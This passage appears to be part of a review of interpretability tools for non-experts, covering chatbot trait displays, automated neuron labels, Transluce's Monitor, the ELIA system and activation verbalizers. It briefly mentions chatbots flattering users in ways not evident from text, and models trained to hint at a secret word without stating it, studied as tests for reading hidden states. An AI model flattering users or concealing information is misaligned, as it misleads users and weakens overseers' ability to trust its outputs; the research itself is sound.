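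The first session gives some reason for doubt. Nobody had a display, and the average error in people's ratings, measured against the scores, rose from 0.57 before the chat to 0.64 after it for the assistant, and from 0.63 to 0.69 for the role-play chatbot. Karny and colleagues conclude that seeing a chatbot's replies does not help people form an accurate picture of its underlying behaviour. But the same result would appear if people had learned something true about the chatbot that the scores missed.

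The researchers chose not to rate the replies with a classifier, because a model might flatter the user in ways that are not evident from the text. This reasoning is sound for sycophancy, since a user may be unable to tell whether the chatbot agrees with them because they are right. It is much weaker for empathy or romance, which users encounter only in what the chatbot writes. For those traits, people who had not seen the display could have rated the replies in the transcripts, which would have given the study an independent standard.

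The later paper *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, including Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) proposes a way of classifying tools that let people inspect or change a model's internals. It lists the two MIT displays and TalkTuner as the only ones for lay users, and puts the MIT displays under "decision support". The paper has no user study, so it adds no evidence that the displays work. It does mention a relevant weakness, that directions used for steering often generalise poorly beyond the data they came from.

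*PatchLens* (2026) tested another tool for non-experts, which lets them view a model's intermediate predictions and patch its activations in a web browser. The study of 61 people used a knowledge test, a measure that did not come from the display. It detected no difference between people who used this tool and people who used an established teaching tool, although it could have missed a small one.

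### A kind chatbot with a negative empathy score

Participant P224 in the second study used the role-play chatbot with the live display. They asked for advice on making friends and getting into audiobook narration. Afterwards they called the chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the highest possible empathy rating, +1. Its empathy score had been negative on every turn, averaging −0.38. At the sixth turn it fell to −0.64, and the display flagged the drop. P224 had looked at the display but ignored it, explaining that they could read the replies and judge for themselves.

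P224 misjudged empathy by 1.38, which would give a calibration error of 0.56 even with perfect ratings on the other five traits. Karny and colleagues present this as a case where the display showed the right information and the user didn't use it, though they acknowledge that the replies read as supportive "on the surface".

Perhaps kind wording did mislead P224. Chatbots produce warm phrases easily, and a reply can open with sympathy but then ignore what the person needs. The score might have reflected a detachment that a reader would notice only later, in worse advice or a colder reply to something painful. Some evidence suggests that such scores are informative. *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) found a correlation of 0.71 between probe readings and a behavioural measure of empathy. This correlation is strong but leaves about half of the variation unexplained, so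 a reading could easily be wrong about a particular conversation.

Another participant, P146, offers better support for the score because they could not see it change, so the changes could not have influenced their opinion. P146 had the static display, which showed the assistant as very slightly empathetic (+0.08). When P146 began asking about retirement accounts, the hidden live score fell to −0.65 and averaged −0.51 over the next nine turns. P146 found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and rated its empathy at −0.7.

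Alternatively, the score for P224's chatbot may have been wrong. The instructions used to find the empathy direction contrasted compassion with a focus on facts, so the direction may partly separate emotional conversations from practical ones. If so, a kind, factual answer about audiobook work could score as unempathetic. The published cases fit this suspicion. P146's score fell when the subject changed to personal finance, and a fourth participant, P229, asked nine questions that ranged from national politics to retirement savings and got an average empathy score of −0.46.

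The program also takes its reading at the last token of the user's message, before the chatbot has started its reply. The score is therefore a forecast of the reply, and the user's words may affect it. In the researchers' simulated conversations with the role-play chatbot, a message designed to bring out empathy raised the score by 0.69 on average. That rise is accurate if the chatbot then replied with more empathy, but it could also occur just because the message was emotional.

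Using a direction taken from replies at the moment before a reply may also cause errors. In *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, Jisun (2026) compared a direction for one component of empathy, taken just before a reply, with a direction taken from the replies themselves. In three models, including the one P224 used, the two were almost perpendicular, with cosines between 0.13 and 0.20, where 1 means the same direction. The two directions also came from different texts, so the difference in position may not be the only cause.

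A single score for empathy may be too simple as well. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied the same Llama model and found separate directions for acknowledging a person's feelings, interpreting their situation and asking them to say more. Some of these directions are partly opposed. For example, steering the model towards asking more questions made it acknowledge feelings less. Giving the model various personas also changed how empathetic its replies were, but only about 3% of the resulting change in activations (measured in squared length) lay along the three directions. A score built from compassionate and detached instructions could easily miss the kind of empathy that a role-play chatbot expresses.

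The second reading seems more likely for P224, at least if "empathetic" means what an ordinary user would have understood from the rating form. P146's case prevents a firm conclusion, and Karny and colleagues chose these four cases as examples, not as a representative sample.

Independent ratings of the transcript could help settle the matter, but they would need care. When Jisun asked six volunteers to compare pairs of replies designed to differ in warmth, they chose the intended one in only 23 of 42 judgements. Two language models and a specialised classifier were much better at distinguishing replies to emotional messages from replies to neutral ones, but that is a much coarser distinction.

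The scores could also be tested without changing the user's message. *Don't Ask* (2026) did this for probes of states such as wellbeing. The experimenters selected turns from ten-turn conversations and told the model to answer "in the happiest way possible", or in the opposite way. They then deleted the instruction and read the probe on the new reply. The readings differed in the expected direction for all 32 combinations of model and concept, and significantly for 31 of them. A similar test of the empathy direction could compare warm and cold replies to P224's questions about audiobooks, to find out whether the score distinguishes them when the topic stays the same.

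## Neuron descriptions: explaining an answer by the units that fired

The MIT panels show only a few traits that researchers chose in advance, so a user can't see whether an answer depended on anything else. Labelling every neuron would remove this limit. When the chatbot gave a strange answer, a user could look up which neurons were active and read what each one stands for. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in the second MIT study, has 458,752 neurons, which is far too many to label by hand, so researchers have language models write the labels.

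### Writing a description and scoring it

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the usual method at OpenAI. They used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. The method has four steps:

1. Run a large collection of texts through the model and keep those on which the neuron reaches its highest values.
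2. Show these texts and the neuron's values to a language model, the *explainer*, which writes a short description of what activates the neuron.
3. Give the description and some new texts to a *simulator*, another language model, which predicts the neuron's value on every token without seeing the real ones.
4. Score the description by how well the predictions match the real values.

The score is the correlation between the predictions $s_i$ and the real values $a_i$:

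$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})(a_i - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2}}$$

Suppose a neuron has the values 0, 0, 8, 2 and 5 on the words "Essays are due on Friday". The simulator predicts 1, 0, 9, 0 and 5 from the description "deadlines", which scores 52/√(62 × 48), or 0.95. It predicts 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 from the description "days of the week", which scores 20/√(80 × 48), or 0.32. The second description fits the neuron's activity on "Friday" but misses "due", the word that activates it most.

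Most of the GPT-2 descriptions were closer to the second case. In its announcement, which AI Singapore (2024) reposted, OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly and that even GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did. Choi, Huang and colleagues later labelled every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the research lab Transluce, and their paper, *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), reports that the GPT-2 descriptions scored 0.151 on average.

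Their main improvement was to write many descriptions of each neuron and keep the best. For one neuron in the last layer, the texts that activated it most included the words "OBTAIN" and "NOTABUG" and the Italian "stabilito". The description "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while one that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. The neuron was responding to spelling, which is easy to miss when the texts have such different subjects.

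Llama's neurons can also take negative values, because each one multiplies two numbers:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_1 \cdot z)\,(w_2 \cdot z), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(t) = t \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(t)$$

Here $z$ is the input to the MLP. SiLU is close to zero when $t$ is very negative, so the first factor works as a gate, and when the gate is open the second factor determines the sign. Choi and colleagues describe the two signs, or *poles*, separately. One neuron has its highest values on phrases like "east coast" and its lowest on places in the Pacific Northwest.

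The whole job cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. On a sample of 100 neurons, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and a human expert's averaged 0.55. The expert, one of the researchers, had tried about three descriptions per neuron, compared with 25 for the machine. The simulator had also been trained on machine-written descriptions, which may have raised their scores. With a simulator that lacked this training, the averages fell to 0.38 for the machine and 0.34 for the expert.

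Researchers label SAE features in the same way. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open pipeline for this at the research group EleutherAI. Predicting a value for every token is slow, so they introduced five cheaper tests:

- *Detection* asks a judge model which of several texts activate the feature, given its label.
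- *Fuzzing* highlights some tokens and asks whether they are the ones that activated it.
- *Surprisal* scoring measures whether the label makes the activating texts easier for a language model to predict.
- *Embedding* scoring uses the label as a search query and checks whether it retrieves the activating texts.
- *Intervention* scoring changes the feature and tests whether the label fits the effect on the model's output.

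Intervention scoring is the only one of these methods that tests what a feature does. It found interpretable features that the others missed, presumably because those features' effects are easier to describe than the texts that activate them.

### Bible verses and 9.11

Transluce built its neuron descriptions into Monitor (2024), an interface that shows a conversation with Llama beside the neurons involved. An AI assistant groups neurons with related descriptions, and users can strengthen a group or switch it off.

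In Transluce's best-known example, a user asks which is larger, 9.8 or 9.11, and Llama picks 9.11. Monitor found groups of neurons related to the September 11 attacks and to Bible verses. Both could explain the error, because 11 September comes after 8 September and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. With these neurons switched off, Llama answered that 9.8 was larger.

Since the answer changed, the neurons evidently helped to produce the error. The further claim that Llama treated the numbers as Bible verses depends on the neurons' labels being accurate. While using the interface, Choi and colleagues found that some "Bible" neurons were active on texts with nothing biblical in them. A neuron with that label might respond to any pair of numbers separated by a punctuation mark, in which case the error would have a more ordinary explanation.

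The question also has only two likely answers, so any disturbance large enough to move Llama off the wrong one will probably produce the right one, whatever the neurons stand for. Switching off an equally large group of unrelated neurons would test this. If the verse explanation is right, switching off the original neurons should help Llama on pairs such as 7.9 and 7.12, where verse order and decimal order conflict, and help little on 7.8 and 7.9, where they agree. It should also make Llama worse at saying which of two verses comes later.

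A reader who commented on *Introducing Transluce* used Monitor in the same way on a different mistake. Llama had answered that there are no rs in "berry". The active neurons included groups for currency and Indian cities, which suggested that the model had taken "rs" for the abbreviation of rupees. When the reader suppressed those groups, Llama correctly answered that there are two. This explanation may well be right, but it comes from one user's report of one question.

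### When the label doesn't fit the conversation

A description written from a neuron's top texts may be wrong about texts that activate it only weakly. Suppose that in every 10,000 texts, one mentions a deadline and activates a neuron at 10, while 50 mention a price and activate it at 3. The explainer is shown only texts about deadlines, so it writes "deadlines". Choi and colleagues score each description on 20 top texts and five random ones. The chance that any of the five mentions a price is about 2.5%, so "deadlines" will almost certainly score well. But in ordinary conversations, 50 of the 51 texts that activate this neuron are about prices, and a panel would display "deadlines" whenever the neuron was active.

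This matters for Monitor because the neurons that influence an answer aren't always firing at their strongest. Choi and colleagues note that some neurons with a large estimated influence on an answer had activation values outside the range their descriptions cover.

Human ratings can have the same gap. In most studies, people see a neuron's top inputs and say whether the label fits them. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, point out that this method ignores weaker activations and doesn't check whether everything the label describes activates the neuron. For example, the label "cats" would get a perfect rating for a neuron that responds only to Siamese cats.

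Oikarinen and colleagues studied neurons from image models and wanted raters to judge inputs of every kind. This is difficult for rare concepts because the crowd workers they hired mislabelled about 13% of images. If 10 images in 1,000 show a lizard, such workers will correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 129 of the others. The researchers therefore chose the most informative images and combined several ratings statistically, which cut the estimated cost of their study from $108,000 to $720. The best descriptions came from a method that represents a neuron as a weighted mixture of concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". This method beat newer ones that use a language model to write the description.

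### What a neuron adds to the answer

Even an accurate description of when a neuron fires can leave out what it does next. A neuron adds its value $a$ times a fixed list of numbers $w$ to the residual stream. Ignoring rescaling and the effects on later layers, this changes the score of a possible next token $t$ by

$$a\,(w \cdot u_t)$$

where $u_t$ is that token's row of the unembedding matrix. Suppose a chatbot is choosing between "yes" and "no". One neuron has the value 10, but its $w$ favours "yes" by only 0.01 per unit, so it adds 0.1 to the lead of "yes". Another has the value 2 and favours "yes" by 0.6 per unit, so it adds 1.2. A panel that sorts neurons by activation puts the first one on top, although the second contributes twelve times as much.

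A neuron's description can omit a lot. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that helps the model produce "John" for prompts about both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The two prompts have almost nothing in common except the next word, and Transluce's description of what activates the neuron does not mention John.

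### Are neurons legible after all?

Partly because of the low scores in 2023, many researchers concluded that individual neurons responded to too many different things to interpret, and that they should study SAE features instead. Paulo and colleagues reached the same conclusion because SAE features scored much higher than neurons in their tests, even when they kept only the most active neurons in each layer.

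In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, whose idea of using GPT-4 to explain neurons led to the 2023 scores, argued that the field had been wrong. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The OpenAI project had found only about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

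The essay reinterprets the most famous mixed neuron, which responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars in the image model InceptionV1. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article on the debate. Cammarata also retrained the model with later improvements in architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%.

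The essay's main idea about language models is that a neuron's role expands during training from one pattern to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it responded to an arbitrary mixture. A neuron for the *Titanic* also seemed to respond to unrelated text until Cammarata noticed that in many of those cases the next word was "boat". The tool had missed this because it analysed only the preceding words.

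The jump from 1.7% to 90% is partly due to a change in how the figure was measured. The earlier figure came from automatic scores on GPT-2. The later one came from preliminary audits of a much newer model, which required a judgment about what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges that the number depends on that judgment and on how far into the weak activations the auditors look. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. It also reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internals.

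*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, provides firmer evidence from a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen blocks to zero, the model's average prediction error (its loss) rose by only 2.9%. Most weak activations therefore seem to matter little, which is a good answer to the complaint that labels fail on them. Weak activations could still be decisive for a particular answer, because a small average rise can hide a few such cases.

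They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is the easy version of the test, because random text is seldom close to the neuron's subject. Two other results are more impressive. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description restored 73% of the performance that could be recovered after deleting the neuron. A model could also use the descriptions to write texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

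Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, studied neurons' outputs and found that, in the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. So a neuron may have several uses overall but usually only one on a given token, which helps when explaining a single answer. In a second post, they used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

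*ExpertLens* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) starts from the concept instead. For a concept such as "cat", it finds the neurons whose activity best separates texts about it from other texts, then compares how the model and people organise concepts. The neurons matched human judgements about as well as people match each other, and better than SAE features did. This counts in favour of neurons, but the method picks the best neurons for a concept chosen in advance, so it gives little evidence about whether a neuron picked at random has a clear meaning.

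*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) is the most direct reply to Goodfire. It repeats the test of deleting weak activations on 23 open models. With the same permitted rise of 2.9%, the smallest Gemma 3 model must keep 37.9% of its neurons on each token, and the largest must keep 21.5%. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of models that don't use a mixture of experts.

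These figures are compatible with Cammarata's 90%, which inneratom-ai has yet to test, because every one of the 286,000 neurons could have a clear function. They are a bigger problem for explaining an answer, because nobody can read 286,000 labels for one token. A tool like Monitor has to choose a few dozen and group them, so its explanation can mislead by omission even if every label is right. Choi and colleagues report that Monitor's grouping sometimes fails to bring up the informative clusters.

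### Who has used these tools

Almost all the tests above compare descriptions with activations, or one description with another. They measure whether a label is accurate, but not whether reading it helps a person understand the chatbot's answer.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) did run a user study in *ConceptViz*, which tested an interface for exploring SAE features in Google's small Gemma-2-2B. The user types a concept, and the system finds the layers and features whose labels match it best. The system also suggests more precise queries, since a word like "interest" might mean a bank rate or a hobby. The user can then test a label by typing new sentences to see which words activate the feature, or by steering the model with the feature to see whether its output changes as expected from the label. These checks are valuable because GPT-4o-mini wrote the labels from each feature's top texts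 and could therefore make the "deadlines" mistake.

Li and colleagues conclude from the study and two worked examples that ConceptViz makes features easier to find and check. But they designed it for experts on language models, who already know what a layer is and why a label needs checking. A customer who wants to know why a chatbot turned down a refund would need someone, or some program, to turn the labels into an explanation.

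## ELIA: circuit traces put into words for non-experts

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a web application built in Berlin to let people use interpretability methods without a background in the field. ELIA runs three analyses on OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, and shows the results as charts. A second, larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which can read images as well as text, then explains the charts in English or German.

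All three analyses can be followed on the prompt "The capital of France is", which OLMo-2 completes with "Paris".

### Scoring the words in the prompt

*Token attribution* scores how much each earlier token influenced each token the model wrote. ELIA computes the scores with *Inseq* (2023), a software library with many attribution methods, and displays them as a heatmap in which brighter cells mean higher scores.

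The simplest way to score "France" is to remove it and see how far the probability of "Paris" falls. Faster methods use the gradient, which is the rate at which the output would change if an input number changed slightly. But a gradient can miss an important word. Suppose the model's score for "Paris" rises in step with the strength of "France" until that strength reaches 1, then stays level. If the actual strength is 2, the gradient is zero, although removing "France" would remove the whole effect. A common remedy, *integrated gradients*, averages the gradient along a path from a blank input $x'$ to the real input $x$:

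$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the output score. In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so "France" gets 2 × 0.5 = 1, its full contribution.

The heatmap explanation that Eidt and Feldhus published highlights "The", "of" and a full stop, with peak scores of 0.23, 0.27 and 0.32, rather than "capital" and "France", as one might expect. The heatmap covers everything OLMo-2 wrote, including the start of a second sentence, and the full stop had its highest score for "It", the first word of that sentence. To find out why the model wrote "Paris", a user has to look at the scores for that word alone.

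ELIA also includes an "Influence Tracer", which retrieves training documents that resemble the prompt. However, a document can resemble the prompt without having influenced the answer.

### Comparing the prompt with known tasks

*Function vector analysis* estimates what kind of task the prompt sets. Eidt and Feldhus collected prompts for 120 categories, such as naming a country's capital, translating into German and detecting spam. For each category $c$, they averaged OLMo-2's last-layer activations $h_i$ at the final token of the $n$ prompts. ELIA then measures how closely the activation $h$ for a new prompt points in the same direction as each average:

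$$v_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i, \qquad \cos(h, v_c) = \frac{h \cdot v_c}{\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert v_c \rVert}$$

A three-dimensional plot shows the prompt among the categories, using the three directions along which the activations vary most.

The France prompt is an awkward test of this method because it is one of the example prompts for the "country capital" category, so the analysis compares its activation with an average that includes it. If a category had five prompts whose activations were orthogonal and equally long, each activation would still have a cosine of $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45, with the average. A prompt from outside the collection, such as "The capital of Peru is", would be a fairer test.

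ELIA's averages are also much weaker evidence than the function vectors they are named after. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for a direction that would make a model *perform* a task. They started with plain averages like ELIA's, taken from prompts that demonstrated a task through examples. They then added these averages to the activations for new prompts with no examples. Across six tasks, including naming capitals, this raised the accuracy of GPT-J, an older open model, only from 5.5% to 9.5%.

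They then searched for the parts of the model that carry the task. A layer's attention consists of several *heads*, each of which moves information between tokens in its own way. Todd and colleagues gave the model a prompt $\tilde{p}$ whose examples had shuffled answers, so that the task was unclear. They replaced one head's output $a$ with its average $\bar{a}$ from properly matched examples and measured how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rose:

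$$\mathrm{CIE} = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

They did this for all 448 heads in GPT-J. They added the average outputs of the ten most influential heads to get a function vector, which raised accuracy on prompts without examples to 57.5%. Plain averages did better when the prompt contained shuffled examples, raising accuracy from 39.1% to 79.5%, but function vectors raised it to 90.8%.

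ELIA only compares directions, so it doesn't test whether its averages can change OLMo-2's behavior. Its use of the last layer is also a weakness. Todd and colleagues found that even their function vectors had much less effect when added to late layers, probably because the model has to carry out the task in the layers that follow. The model chooses the next token directly from the last activation, so ELIA may be grouping prompts by the kind of word that comes next. A close match with "country capital" describes the prompt reasonably well but doesn't explain how OLMo-2 arrived at "Paris".

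### A trace with 512 features per layer

Of the three analyses, the circuit trace comes closest to describing the steps the model takes to reach its answer. It is similar to the attribution graphs that Ameisen and colleagues made for Claude, but smaller, and it uses the same kind of transcoder, whose features can write to every later layer. Each feature has an AI-written label.

ELIA's transcoder has only 512 features per layer, or one for every eight of the 4,096 numbers in OLMo-2's activations. A feature dictionary normally has many more features than the activation has numbers. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a transcoder of this type with 65,536 features per layer for a model about a seventh the size of OLMo-2. They used 300 million tokens of text and eight specialised processors for 17 hours. Across the models they tested, such transcoders accounted for about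 70–80% of the variation in what the transcoders imitated. ELIA's transcoder was trained for 1,500 steps with 16 text samples in each.

With so few features, each one probably has to cover many concepts, and the labels for the France prompt are indeed broad. They include "country capitals" in layer 4, "country-related terms" in layer 10, "geographical references" in layer 21 and "country names" in layer 31. These labels would fit "The capital of Peru is" just as well, so they reveal little about how the model got from France to Paris. Qwen nevertheless used them to generate an explanation in which early layers recognise key terms, middle layers relate them to each other and late layers produce the answer. The explanation included the claim that the "country names" feature "likely plays a crucial role" in identifying Paris.

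### Checking the explanation claim by claim

A model that writes about a chart may misread it or invent details. To catch these errors, ELIA splits Qwen's text into claims and checks each one. If a claim names a token or a feature, a program compares it with the analysis data. For example, if the text mentions a "country capitals" feature in layer 4, the program checks whether the trace contains one. If a claim is an interpretation, Qwen judges whether it is reasonable.

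Between 86.8% and 100% of claims passed the check, depending on the analysis and the language. For circuit traces, the paper's text reports perfect scores, but its table shows 96.0% to 97.8%. The rates are high either way, and the check helps catch invented features and wrong numbers.

Some of the claims that passed are still wrong or unsupported. Qwen wrote that the word "of" helped connect "capital" to "France", "ensuring" that the model gave the right answer. The program passed this claim because the average attribution score for "of" was 0.15, above the threshold of 0.08. The check confirmed that the score was high, but not that "of" had connected anything or that the answer depended on it.

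Another claim was about the influence of "the period at the end of the prompt". The prompt, "The capital of France is", has no period at the end, so the period in the heatmap presumably came after "Paris". The claim passed because a period did have a high score.

Qwen also wrote that high activation levels in the late layers suggested "strong confidence" in the output. Acting as judge, Qwen approved this claim on the grounds that late layers combine information to produce the final output. But late layers would do the same for a prompt to which OLMo-2 had no clear answer. The natural measure of confidence is the probability OLMo-2 gave to "Paris", which a program could have looked up. A judge that is the same model as the writer is likely to repeat the writer's mistakes, and here Qwen accepted a general remark about language models as evidence about one answer.

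In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a stricter test, adapted from the scoring of neuron descriptions. They group the neurons in a trace and have a language model describe what activates each group and which answers it promotes. Another model then makes predictions from the description, and the score is again the correlation between those predictions and the actual values. Vague descriptions tend to score lower because they lead to poor predictions.

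On questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", automatic descriptions of which answers a group promotes scored 0.81 on average, while human-written labels scored 0.65. Descriptions of what activates a group had almost equal averages (0.77 and 0.78). The scores also showed where individual descriptions failed. For a group that promotes "Austin", the automatic description of what activates it scored 0.44, while the human label scored 0.67.

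### When the trace itself is wrong

ELIA's pass rates measure whether the text agrees with the analysis. They would be just as high if Qwen accurately described a trace that misrepresented OLMo-2.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows how this can happen with the type of transcoder ELIA uses. The researchers built a tiny network by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. It reported whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. Its first layer made the comparisons and its second layer combined them. A transcoder trained to imitate the network reproduced its outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features. It had learned a lookup table from the inputs straight to the final result.

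The training objective encourages such shortcuts because it penalises active features, and a feature that is already active in an early layer can write to later layers with little added penalty. Skipping the intermediate step therefore incurs a smaller penalty than representing it. An explanation of this trace could pass every check against the data and still describe a one-step computation that the network never performed. In preliminary evidence from real language models, transcoders that write to all later layers and transcoders that write only to their own layer sometimes gave sharply different accounts of the same behaviour. This doesn't establish that ELIA's traces have this fault, but checking an explanation against its trace could not detect it.

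Eidt and Feldhus also intervened on the model by deleting parts of the trace and comparing the effects with those of random deletions. If deleting the "country names" feature lowers the probability of "Paris" more than a random deletion does, the trace includes something that matters to the answer.

However, a larger effect than random deletion is weak evidence, because most parts of a large model have little to do with any one answer. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment on deceptive answers, even the features that were a poor guide to the model's behaviour had a much larger effect than random ones. A stricter test would use features that are equally active on the prompt but have unrelated labels. Even if the chosen feature had a clearly larger effect than those, the result would support the choice of feature, but not the label "country names" or the explanation Qwen built around it.

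The France prompt also makes it hard to tell a good trace from a bad one, because it has no obvious intermediate step to look for. The Dallas question does have one, since a model that answers it in two steps should represent Texas, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used 100 questions of this kind to test a method in which GPT-5 mini labels the features in a trace of Gemma-2-2B and groups them by meaning. The method found a group for the intermediate place in 97 cases. Suppressing that group made the right answer less likely, and doubling the group's strength made it more likely.

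This is much better evidence than a pass rate, because the researchers knew what to look for and then tested it on the model. The method costs about five cents for a small graph, while a person may need one or two hours to do the same work. But when Patel and colleagues tried the method on arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to reveal the known structure. A written explanation based on them could easily have missed the two paths that researchers found in Claude's addition.

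### Eighteen students

Eidt and Feldhus tested ELIA with 18 computer science students. The students rated its clarity, ease of use and plausibility, answered comprehension questions, and gave interviews about their experience.

Participants with the most experience of language models answered every comprehension question correctly, for an average score of 1.00, while the intermediate group averaged 0.98 and the novices 0.95. The correlation between experience and score was not statistically significant ($\rho = 0.30$, $p = 0.23$). The published abstract concludes that the AI-written explanations "successfully bridged the knowledge gap" and that ELIA "effectively leveled the playing field".

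The study can't support this, mainly because every participant had the explanations. Without a group that saw only the charts, nobody can tell how much the text contributed. The novices might have scored 0.95 or 0.60 from the charts alone.

The questions may also have been too easy to reveal a gap. When nearly everyone gets nearly everything right, people who understand the material well can't score much higher than people who barely follow it. *PatchLens*, the browser tool for viewing and patching activations, used a harder test of how language models produce text. Its users averaged 7.44 out of 13, and users of the established teaching tool averaged 8.66. That comparison was inconclusive, but both groups had plenty of room to score higher.

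The correlation is also weak evidence that the groups did equally well. Scores rose with experience across all three groups, and a correlation of 0.30 is not negligible, but with 18 people it would have had to reach about 0.47 to be significant. If the true correlation were 0.30, a study of this size would miss it more than three times out of four. A study would need about 85 people to have a good chance of detecting it. In addition, the "novices" were computer science students, who are likely to be more comfortable with technical charts than most chatbot users.

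Ratings can't show whether an explanation is correct, since people may find a wrong one clear and plausible. In the PatchLens study, PatchLens users rated their own understanding slightly higher than the comparison group rated theirs (3.45 against 3.30 out of 5), but they answered fewer questions correctly (57% against 67%). Neither difference was statistically clear.

The interviews are more informative about design. The students preferred views they could explore, and repeatedly praised the three-dimensional task plot and a tool that isolates a chosen feature's connections as "very clear". They found the heatmaps confusing, and the main circuit graph often overwhelmed them because it showed so much at once.

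Trouble with heatmaps seems to be common. Before designing PatchLens, its developers ran a workshop on a related technique with 13 philosophy graduate students. Ten of them were slightly or not at all familiar with heatmaps, and several students wanted to follow the model's intermediate predictions token by token instead. Some said their trust in the technique came from talking to the facilitators, not from its output.

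ELIA's users also often relied on a facilitator for context, so some of their understanding may have come from the facilitator. They asked for summaries and tooltips that would provide this context automatically. Their favourite plot should also be interpreted carefully, because it compresses thousands of numbers into three and shows only which prompts have similar activations. A student could easily see that the France prompt sits near "country capital" and still not know what made OLMo-2 write "Paris".

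## Natural language autoencoders: turning activations into text

A language model wrote ELIA's explanations from charts. Other researchers train a language model, called a *verbalizer*, to take the activation itself as input and write about it in ordinary language. The first trained verbalizers answered questions about an activation. In May 2026 Anthropic published the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), a method that needs neither questions nor a set of correct answers.

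### Questions about an activation

Nobody has a collection of activations with correct descriptions attached, so Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, made labels indirectly. They recorded a chatbot's activations in conversations where it was instructed to behave a certain way, such as acting like a pirate. Because they knew the instruction, they also knew the right answers to questions such as what tone the assistant was taking. They then trained a second language model to give those answers from the activations.

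Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened the training to about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions with known answers, such as whether a film review is positive, and a task that needs no labels, which is to predict the words just before or after the place the activation came from. To feed an activation $v$ to the model, they put a placeholder in its prompt and, at an early layer, add $v$ to the placeholder's own activation $h$:

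$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The scaling makes the addition as long as $h$ itself, so the method works for activations of any size.

One of their tests used models trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without writing it. When asked for the word, the oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool for reading internals, even though it had not been trained on activations from a model with a secret. But oracles often guess wrongly, and because their training doesn't teach them to express doubt, a wrong guess looks like any other answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports modest improvements from better training data.

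### Whose knowledge is in the answer?

A verbalizer is a language model with knowledge of its own. If it can tell from an activation that the text mentioned the United States, it can answer "the dollar" to a question about currency, even if the model under study (the target) had not represented the dollar. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, found that earlier tests could not rule this out. An ordinary model given the original text but no activation answered 64% of such questions correctly on Llama, the same as a LatentQA-style verbalizer. On another model, Ministral, it answered 68% correctly and the verbalizer 61%.

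The researchers then invented some people and trained the target model on their biographies. When each person's details matched the stereotypes attached to their name, the verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the details so that names no longer predicted them, accuracy fell to 3%. It was zero when the countries, foods and sports were made up.

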